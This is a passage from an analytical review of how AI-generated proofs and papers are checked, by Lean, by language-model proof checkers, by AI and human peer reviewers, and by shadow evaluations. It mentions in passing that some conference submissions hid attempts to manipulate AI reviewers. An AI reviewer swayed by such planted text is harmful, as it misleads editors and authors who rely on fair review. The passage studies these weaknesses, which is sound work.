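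The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says the three withdrawals followed a discovery by outside experts.

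The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but some of the 14 revisions may have been minor, and other errors probably remain. The three withdrawals show how one mistake can spread when a model builds several papers on the same result.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about results that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. In late November, most of the release had not yet been independently reviewed.

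### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A result with a Lean proof can still mislead someone who reads only the paper. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a swarm of agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The announcement came with a Lean proof and a 166-page report. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, mathematicians were still checking whether the formal statement matched the claim.

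In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If that is right, the theorem is proved, but the Lean code doesn't show whether the 166-page written proof is correct.

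OpenAI gave five physicists a 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and they kept it private while they examined it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics department blog, describes their published assessment of the main result as mostly a check that the Lean proof agrees with the written claims. People can apparently do this kind of checking when it is assigned to them.

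The post is scathing about how little that check settles. OpenAI had presented one part of the manuscript as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, but according to the post, the construction lacks a Higgs field, which is an essential part of that theory. If so, even a perfect match between the Lean proof and the theorem would not support OpenAI's claim about the Standard Model.

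### Could a machine check the meaning?

Kallel and El Louadi think that a machine can't check whether a formal statement means the right thing, even in principle. They take the argument from James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988. It runs as follows:

1. A mechanical check can compare only formal objects.
2. The conjecture is informal, so somebody must first write it as a formal statement.
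3. Whether that new statement means what the conjecture means is the question we started with.
4. The regress ends only when a person judges that some formal text says what mathematicians meant.

This argument seems right about proof, since no derivation in Lean can establish what an English sentence means. But its first step is false if "mechanical check" includes language models. A model can read the prose conjecture beside the Lean statement and judge whether they match, with no formal version in between. Neither a model's judgement nor a person's is guaranteed to be correct, so if a person's can end the regress, a model's can too. The important difference is how often each is wrong.

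Kallel and El Louadi anticipate part of this reply, pointing out that researchers test automatic translation on informal and formal statements that people have already matched, so the tests can't show that a translation of a new conjecture is correct. That is true, but nobody can guarantee that a human referee has read a new conjecture correctly either, and we trust referees partly because they have been right before.

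A bigger worry is that the checks may not be independent. If one model writes the proof, translates the statement and reviews the translation, a single misunderstanding could pass through all three steps. The August metadata suggests roughly this arrangement.

Machines can also use ordinary formal proof to reduce what a person has to judge. If the library already defines a notion, Lean can check a proof that the local definition is equivalent. A model can test a definition on known cases. In the Goldbach example, asking for a proof that 9 is not prime would have exposed the mistake immediately. Two models could translate the same conjecture separately and try to derive each version from the other. In Flyspeck, an attempt to derive the version with one constant from the other would have got stuck at the quantifiers.

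A person would still have to make the final judgement after these tests, but could have far fewer than 218 definitions to check. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, and want journals to name the person who certified the statement.

### Language models as proof checkers

Many proofs have no Lean version because Lean's library lacks the necessary definitions or because formalizing them would take too long. A language model can check such a proof as written, but it can't guarantee that the proof is correct, so the share of errors it misses matters a great deal.

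First Proof is a series of research problems that mathematicians encountered in their own work and gave to AI systems to solve. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the answers are hard to verify without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki recount that one of OpenAI's attempts seemed likely to be correct until experts criticized it.

In the second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turned the referee reports into a grading benchmark, using only the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these contained a total of 24 errors, and the other three were sound.

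One method imitates the structure of a formal proof without the formal language. A model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the earlier ones are correct, and a final step decides which of the reported errors are serious. In one olympiad proof, an early step showed only that a set couldn't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used this as if all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The model flagged the unjustified step when the two claims appeared side by side in a short module.

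Recall is the share of the errors identified by referees that the checker also found, and precision is the share of the checker's complaints that matched one of those errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method had a recall of 0.66 (about 16 of the 24 errors) and a precision of 0.77. When the same model read the whole proof, its recall was 0.54 (about 13 errors) and its precision was 0.76.

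Running the check several times helped little because the runs mostly missed the same errors. Repeated runs raised the modular method's recall only to 0.71, so it still missed 29% of the errors, and the simpler method barely improved. If each run had missed 34% of the errors independently, two runs together would have missed only about 12%.

These figures are rough. The sample had only sixteen proofs, and the three sound ones are far too few to estimate how often the method would reject good work. Proofs on which referees agree may also be easier to judge than the rest. GPT-5.5 helped to grade its own results by compiling the list of errors from the referee reports and deciding which complaints matched it.

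Stricter checking can catch more flawed proofs, but it can also fail to verify valid ones. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested 21 First Proof proofs, ten of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Sun then made the model write out every step in more detail and give a source for each outside theorem. This version rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. One of these failed because the model did not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists in that area take for granted.

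Catching ten out of ten flawed proofs is limited evidence that a checker is reliable, because one that misses a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Cost matters too if every proof needs dozens of model calls. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models. The test proofs were model-written answers to olympiad-level problems, which human experts had graded. Naik and colleagues scored each checker by its balanced accuracy, which in terms of the miss rate m and the pass rate a is

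**(a + 1 − m) / 2**

This ranged from 76.6% for the weakest small model to 87.7% for the best frontier model. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent, meaning they were less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

The small models rejected sound proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but they let through flawed proofs more often, by an average of 13.3 percentage points. Some repeated a proof's flawed reasoning and approved it. Others filled in a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

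Better prompts closed much of the gap. Naik and colleagues combined 12 calls to the same small model, some with general instructions and some with specific ones, such as to check how the proof uses known theorems. They accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and brought the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 level with frontier models. Smaller models can therefore be good enough to check olympiad proofs with carefully designed prompts. It is still unclear whether that holds for research proofs, where the mathematics may be unfamiliar to the model.

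### Correct proofs that explain little

A proof can pass all these checks and still be of little use to mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard makes this complaint about many AI-generated papers, according to RMF24. He thinks a proof should be correct and also help people understand why the result is true, and that AI sometimes explains this very badly. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, of the University of Arkansas, mentions a paper that correctly solved a long-standing open problem but struck at least one reader as essentially makeshift.

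The October release prompted the same reaction. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Not every manuscript was this bad, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

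A correct Lean version of an unreadable proof establishes that the theorem is true, so other researchers can use the theorem. But they can't apply the proof's method to other problems, and the method is often more valuable than the answer. The May result led to new work so quickly partly because five people had already put it into a form others could read.

Doing the same for the October release would take 1,860 person-weeks, or about 40 years of one person's work, if each of the 372 problems took five mathematicians a week. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, has argued that the bottleneck in mathematics is moving from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. Tao also thinks that publishing discoveries in bulk without context or explanation could harm the whole field.

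Tao sees another danger in how quickly AI can now attack a problem. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project has time to develop. Mathematicians may then stop sharing their most promising ideas with one another.

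## Language models as reviewers

Besides checking proofs, language models can read a whole paper in almost any field and write a referee-style report within minutes, usually for no more than a few dollars. They can notice faults that test suites and proof checkers don't cover, such as a conclusion that goes beyond what the experiments show. But they miss some flaws, as they do when checking proofs.

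### How a model reviewer works

The simplest model reviewer is a single prompt that asks for a referee report on an attached paper. Larger systems divide up the work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of AAAI-26, a large AI conference.

The system converted each PDF to text and gave the model both versions. The model then assessed the paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage could use the results of earlier ones. The model could run code while checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web while judging significance. Finally, it drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper.

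*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper one passage at a time. The tool compares each passage with the neighbouring text and with a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. This lets it detect, for example, that a symbol no longer means what it meant several sections earlier.

Other developers train a model on past reviews. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, learned from about 79,000 reviews for two machine-learning conferences. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers and found that the model caught fewer than 2% of them. It had presumably learned to write like a referee but not to check papers for errors.

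### Agreement with human scores

The AAAI-26 system gave no scores, but at Agents4Science 2025 the models' scores decided which papers went on to human review. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They first had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score old ICLR papers, and refined the instructions to bring the models' scores closer to the human ones. Each model then rated all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, and the organizers accepted 48 of them.

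GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23, so whether a paper passes a fixed threshold depends on which models score it. Without Gemini, the average would have fallen from about 3.2 to 2.65, and probably far fewer papers would have reached 4.0. The correlation between pairs of models' scores averaged 0.48.

On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73, more than half of the five-point range. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only positive results. No expert read the other 174 papers, so the trial can't show how many good papers the models rejected.

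Even close agreement with human scores would be weak evidence that a language model reviews accurately. Human verdicts are noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which one conference committee rejected about half of the papers that another had accepted. Even a perfect reviewer would often disagree with verdicts like these, and a poor one could match them fairly well by learning which papers people tend to like.

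Nguyen and colleagues' results show that an AI reviewer can usually identify the less highly regarded of two papers and still miss most planted errors. They paired highly regarded papers with less regarded ones, based on citations, awards and review scores, and counted how often a reviewer made more comments on the weaker paper. OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 did so for 83% of pairs, and a single prompt to a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did so for 80%. On a separate test with planted errors, OpenAIReview found 71.6%, while the DeepSeek prompt found only 31.0%. The pairs came from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned in training which papers became famous.

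### How many planted errors reviewers find

Researchers can test a reviewer more reliably by planting errors, because they then know what it should find. They insert an error into a sound paper, ask for a review and check whether the review mentions the error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did this with psychology papers. *FLAWS* (2025) planted errors that undermine a paper's key claims, and *ProReviewer* (2026) planted errors in findings, results and conclusions.

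| Study | Planted errors | Found by the best single reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight subject areas | Four types | 71.6% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 70.6% |
| Biswas and colleagues, AI | 783 | 63.9% |
| *FLAWS* | 713 | 39.1% |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | 27% |

The two lowest figures come from weaker models and harder errors. The best model in *FLAWS* was GPT-5, which had ten guesses at each error, and *ProReviewer* used a model with only 8 billion parameters. The highest figures come from 2026 models, which still miss between a fifth and a third of the errors.

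The choice of model matters most, but instructions matter too. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

Tools help if the reviewer uses them. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to open the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the false claims about citations in astrophysics. Claude Code, a coding agent, could download papers but never did, and it found at most 26.7%. In machine learning, several models did about as well as Skepthical without opening the sources, probably because they had learned the literature in training.

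Reviewers usually find more blatant errors than subtle ones, but there are exceptions. In the machine-learning papers, nine reviewers found an average of 71% of the subtlest general errors, such as typos, and 81% of the most blatant, but only 45% of those in between, such as a results section that didn't match the methods. Eleven systems together missed seven of the 100 errors in Litvak's test, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it.

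These percentages may not apply to natural errors. Language models planted most of the errors and judged most of the reviews, and nobody knows how often each type of error occurs in real papers. If most natural errors are omissions, the percentages are too high.

A reviewer can also find more errors by making more complaints, including false ones. Zubeldia and colleagues found that under 10% of most systems' complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false, but complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A shorter set of instructions raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics from 61.3% to 68.9%, but it also raised the share of false complaints from 3.4% to 17.1%.

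### Finding faults and deciding acceptance

There is good evidence that models find real faults. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, significant and well supported. The criticisms came from the official referees and from three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro).

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
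|---|---|---|
| Best human referee of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human referee of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best referee, but more of their criticisms were worth having. The limit of five criticisms per model review may have helped the models, although Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap. A reviewer restricted to five points is likely to leave out minor ones such as typos, and the human referees made almost nine points on average. Unlike the referees, the models also had to quote evidence for every criticism.

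The AAAI-26 survey had similar results. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions of the reviews, not their accuracy.

To decide whether to accept a paper, a reviewer must weigh its faults against its contribution, and models seem worse at this than at finding faults. In the survey's written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. In the planted-error test, the AAAI-26 system caught 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of significance errors. Its significance stage had found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out.

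An editor can't use the number of complaints to decide whether to reject a paper either, because almost every paper gets some. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 each, and at most 71 of them correspond to planted errors. Many of the others may be right, since the original papers had faults too, but rejecting every paper with a complaint would mean rejecting almost all of them. This may also be why the automated reviewers on SciSlopBench did poorly when only their ratings counted.

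Scores are also easier to influence than a list of checkable faults. Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be lenient and open to manipulation, so a paper's writing can affect its rating even if the research stays the same. The organizers of Agents4Science caught two submissions containing attempts to manipulate the reviewers and rejected both, but they can't know how many they missed. Some AAAI-26 respondents feared that authors would start writing to suit the model.

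Language models already influence decisions through human referees who use them privately. Biswas and colleagues cite a *Nature* report that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) reports that a study by Russo and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and chances of acceptance. An editor may also think three reports are independent when the same model drafted two of them.

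### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Independence matters because a second reviewer helps only by catching flaws the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws independently, 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same flaws, 20% still get past both.

Most pairs of models fall somewhere between these cases. If each misses a share m of the flaws and their misses have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

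**m² + r × m(1 − m)**

Zubeldia and colleagues compared six reviewing set-ups on the astrophysics papers and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. With m = 0.2, two such reviewers would together miss 7% to 13% of flaws, fewer than the 20% that one would miss alone but well above the 4% that two independent reviewers would miss.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models running OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed less than 1% instead of 16.7%. Some errors are hard for any reader, so similar training doesn't fully explain the overlap in what the models missed. Running the same model again helps even less. Litvak ran models three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors.

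Reviewers that work differently overlap less in what they find. In astrophysics, Skepthical was the best system at finding citation errors and Claude Code was the best at finding numerical errors, and their detections were almost uncorrelated on both types. Human reviewers overlap even less. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that two models made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two humans. Replacing one of three referees with a model would therefore reduce the diversity of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all three would reduce it a lot, since the three models together raised only 46% of the points that the human referees made.

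A reviewer is most likely to miss the same errors as the author when both are the same model. If a model makes 100 mistakes in a paper, then checks it and fixes the 80 it can recognize, a second copy will find none of the remaining 20, while an independent reviewer with the same 20% miss rate would find 16. A miss rate measured on planted errors doesn't reveal this, because those errors haven't been through the author's own check. Using another company's model as the reviewer may not solve this. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which the larger, more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even across providers.

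### What readers check when writing is cheap

Kuhle's paper, subtitled "Free to Write, Costly to Read", is a mathematical model of what happens when AI makes papers cheaper to write while readers' attention stays fixed. An author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that their paper is correct. Using a correct result is worth V to a reader, using an incorrect one does damage D, and the attention needed to check a paper costs c. The reader can do one of three things:

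- Ignore the paper, for a payoff of 0.
- Trust it without checking, for an average payoff of ρV − (1 − ρ)D.
- Check it and use it only if it is correct, for an average payoff of ρV − c.

Checking an author's work is better than ignoring it if the author's reputation ρ is above c/V, and better than trusting it if ρ is below 1 − c/D. Readers therefore check authors with middling reputations. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, they check authors whose ρ is between 0.2 and 0.9, ignore those below that range and trust those above it.

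As the number of papers grows, they compete for the same attention and c rises. At c = 0.5, readers check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75, and at c = 2/3 they stop checking. They then trust every author with a reputation above 2/3 and ignore the rest, including unknown authors. AI can reverse this only if it reduces the work of checking by a larger proportion than the work of writing.

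Readers might instead ask an AI to summarize what most papers on a question conclude. Kuhle assumes that the question has two possible answers. Careful papers are each right with probability q, independently of one another, while a share s of the literature simply adopts one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, the correct papers make up (1 − s)q of the total. They remain the majority only if

**s < 1 − 1/(2q)**

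With q = 0.8, the limit on s is 37.5%. If 30 of 100 papers copy the AI's mistake, about 56 of the other 70 are correct, and the summary is right. If 40 copy it, only about 48 papers are correct, and the summary repeats the mistake. Papers that use AI only to improve the prose don't count towards s.

Screening by the same AI makes this worse. Kuhle's AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it and a fraction r of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, every correct paper disagrees with it, so the screen removes exactly the work that could correct it. The limit on s falls to

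**1 − 1/(q(1 + r))**

If half of the correct papers get through review (r = 0.5), accepted papers with the AI's wrong answer outnumber the correct ones once more than about 17% of all papers copy that answer. If 30 of 100 papers copy it, only 28 of the 56 correct papers get through, along with all 44 wrong ones. If r is below 0.25, the wrong papers outnumber the correct ones even if nobody copies the AI's answer. With r = 0.2, for example, 100 careful papers would include 80 correct ones, of which 16 would get through, and 20 wrong ones, all of which would.

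Kuhle proposes basing summaries on unrefereed preprints, which raises the limit back to 37.5%. Beyond that, the summaries have to give less weight to papers that copied the AI, which requires knowing the papers' provenance.

The theoretical model uses no data, and its result depends on the assumption that the referee judges papers by their conclusions. The planted-error studies show that actual language-model reviewers also examine calculations, citations and reasoning. A reviewer that rejected wrong papers for bad evidence, even when it agreed with their conclusions, could be better than no screening. None of the studies here measured r, but researchers could estimate it by having language models review sound papers whose conclusions contradict the answers the models usually give.

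### When human reviewers are scarce

Comparing a model with an attentive expert is unfair if no such expert is available, and many preprints get no review at all. AAAI-26 received over 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and had to recruit more than 28,000 people to handle them. Nguyen and colleagues describe a possible "review death spiral", in which overloaded referees make more random decisions, researchers with weak papers see a better chance of acceptance, and their submissions add to the load. A model that helps referees tell good papers from bad could interrupt this cycle. The worst referee in Kim and colleagues' study is perhaps a fairer comparison for an overstretched conference, and all three models made useful criticisms more often than that referee did.

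Suppose a model reviewer accepts a fraction m of the flawed papers that earlier checks missed and a fraction a of the sound papers. Like any other check, it changes the odds that an accepted paper is flawed by a factor of m/a, so adding it lowers the residual error rate only if m is smaller than a.

In the earlier example, the first check accepted 30 flawed papers and 665 sound ones, so 4.3% were flawed. If editors then use a model's reviews to reject 70% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones, the flawed share falls to about 1.5%. But if the model misses the same kinds of flaws as the first check and catches only 10% of the remaining flawed papers, the share stays at 4.3%, even though the editors have rejected about 67 sound papers.

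The reviewer should therefore use a different model and different tools from whatever wrote the paper and from the earlier checks. If authors have already run their papers through the conference's own reviewer, submissions will have fewer flaws, but running it again will catch few of those that remain. A person also needs to confirm serious complaints before they lead to a rejection, which keeps *a* high. This takes time, and in public use about four in ten votes on OpenAIReview's comments were dislikes, mostly for false alarms and nitpicks.

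Someone also has to act on an AI reviewer's valid complaints. In a survey of AAAI-26 committee members, only 13.8% of respondents said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

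## Grading by human experts

People still decided which papers to accept at AAAI-26, as they do at almost every conference and journal. Expert judgement is the most expensive check, and researchers usually test the cheaper ones against it, so it matters how often experts are wrong. Their error rate depends a lot on the task. In blind peer review, a few volunteers each spend some hours on a paper without knowing who wrote it. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the result.

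### How often two committees agree

In 2014 NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, tested its own reviewing by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
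| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, and most of their agreement was about what to reject. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so a rerun with different reviewers would have replaced about half of the conference programme. The committees agreed on 74% of all papers, compared with the 64% expected if both had chosen at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%.

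NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received about five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The process was about as arbitrary as before. Their analysis also suggests that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the decisions more arbitrary.

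In the 2014 table, Committee 2 accepted 27% of all the papers. It accepted 51% of those that Committee 1 had accepted and 18% of those that Committee 1 had rejected. A paper accepted by Committee 1 was therefore about twice as likely as the average paper to be accepted by Committee 2, which makes a single acceptance real but not very strong evidence of quality.

Other conferences can estimate this noise without convening a second committee. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from the ordinary reviews of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. To test the method, it simulates two committees with three reviewers per paper, and the simulated disagreement matches the NeurIPS figure for 2021.

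Much of the noise comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts:

**score = shared quality + reviewer's severity + personal opinion**

A review score can be split into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers see in it, how harshly the reviewer marks every paper, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. In an analysis of about 6,000 scores, the estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once a conference corrects for harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores reflects opinions that the paper's other reviewers don't share. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because people weigh novelty and rigour differently.

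Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the committees were right, since, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, both could accept the papers with the most references. As a rough test, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations, but among the rejected papers they could trace, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, so the reviewers may have been somewhat better at identifying good papers than the result suggests.

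A filter mainly needs to be good at identifying poor papers. But people wrote those papers in 2014, when a weak paper was more likely to look weak. AI slop is harder to catch because it looks competent. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

### Two AI-written papers that passed

Developers have used peer review to show that their systems can do research. The two best-known cases are from 2025. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop paper by the system of the same name. Intology announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that a conference had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi.

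| | The AI Scientist-v2 | Zochi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point people gave it | A workshop's theme | A general research area |
| Ideas | About 40, from which people chose 3 | Not stated |
| Runs | Several per idea, from which people chose the best manuscript | Not stated |
| Human work on the paper | None on its code, text or figures | Figures, minor fixes, checks of results and code, replies to reviewers |
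| Papers submitted | 3 | 1 |
| Papers accepted | 1, withdrawn as agreed beforehand | 1 |
| Usual acceptance rate | 60–80% at workshops | About 20% at this conference |

The workshop, held at ICLR 2025, had invited papers on negative results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave the successful paper 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45%. The paper tested whether adding a term to a network's training objective would help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't.

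A score of 6 or 7 at a workshop is a modest result. If three ordinary human-written papers each had a 60–80% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least one was accepted would be between 94% and 99%. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three papers was good enough for a leading conference, and say they wanted to find out whether the system could get one paper accepted, not how often it would.

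They also examined the accepted paper and found faults that would be hard to see from the manuscript alone. In the code, the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. One caption misdescribed the graph above it, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the overlap. One reviewer recommended acceptance but warned that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

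Zochi's acceptance is harder to dismiss. Its paper, on the safety of language models, appeared in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference. Intology, which sells Zochi, says the paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%. But people checked all the results and code before submission and answered the reviewers themselves, and an earlier version had already been reviewed at a workshop. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi and its developers working together, and the only account of who did what comes from Intology.

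### Unreported attempts

Intology submitted one paper because it considered that contribution valuable enough. This spared the reviewers some work, but it also means people had judged the paper before any referee did. Intology doesn't say in its announcement how many other papers it passed over.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise the same problem about submissions. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many of them, announce the acceptances and never mention the failures. If each of n papers independently has a probability p of acceptance, the probability of at least one acceptance is

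**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each submission has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits seven papers has a 52% chance of at least one acceptance, and one that submits 20 has an 88% chance. After a single acceptance, the developer can announce that its AI has passed peer review, even though the system fails nine times out of ten.

The same formula applies if every paper is flawed and p is the referees' miss rate. A committee that wrongly accepts one flawed paper in ten will probably accept at least one of 20. The attempts may not be fully independent, though, and the chance of an acceptance is lower if all 20 papers share a fault that most referees recognize.

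Selection before submission is harder to correct for, because it changes p by an unknown amount. With The AI Scientist-v2, people chose among ideas and then among finished manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is fair, but a professor's judgment is part of what a research system is supposed to replace. The team could have avoided the last selection by submitting every manuscript, but they didn't want to burden the reviewers. Submitting three at random would have been no more work for anyone and would have given a better measure of the system.

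### Why ideas look better before anyone carries them out

Grading ideas instead of finished papers would save a lot of time, since an expert can read a proposal in minutes. But Kong and colleagues note that AI-generated ideas can seem promising and then turn out weaker when somebody implements them.

The AI Scientist-v2's accepted paper shows how this happens. The original proposal was to test the training method on two standard benchmarks, then on machine translation and on turning questions into database queries, and to compare it with rival approaches. The finished paper tested it on made-up arithmetic expressions. The workshop's reviewers asked for a wider range of tasks, which the proposal had included. Anyone rating the proposal would have given it credit for experiments the system never ran and for a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong.

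Choosing the best-rated idea makes the disappointment worse. Suppose ratings of ideas are as subjective as the NeurIPS scores, where half the variation was personal opinion. If one expert rates an idea two points above the average, a second expert would rate it only one point above on average. The top-rated idea of 40 will therefore tend to get a lower rating from the next reader, even if it is executed perfectly.

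Experts can still rule out ideas that are already known or plainly unworkable by rating written proposals. But these ratings are little help in predicting whether an agent will choose suitable data, notice that an experiment was too small or find a way around a failure. Those abilities mattered most when experts graded whole projects.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to avoid the weaknesses of blind review. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't have seen the answer in training or find it online. The graders know the question better than almost any referee would, and every attempt that reaches them is recorded.

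They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, which they call Personas, is about whether one can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The second is about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data without retraining for each table. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers nobody has labelled yet. The alarm should stay silent if the data change without making the model less accurate.

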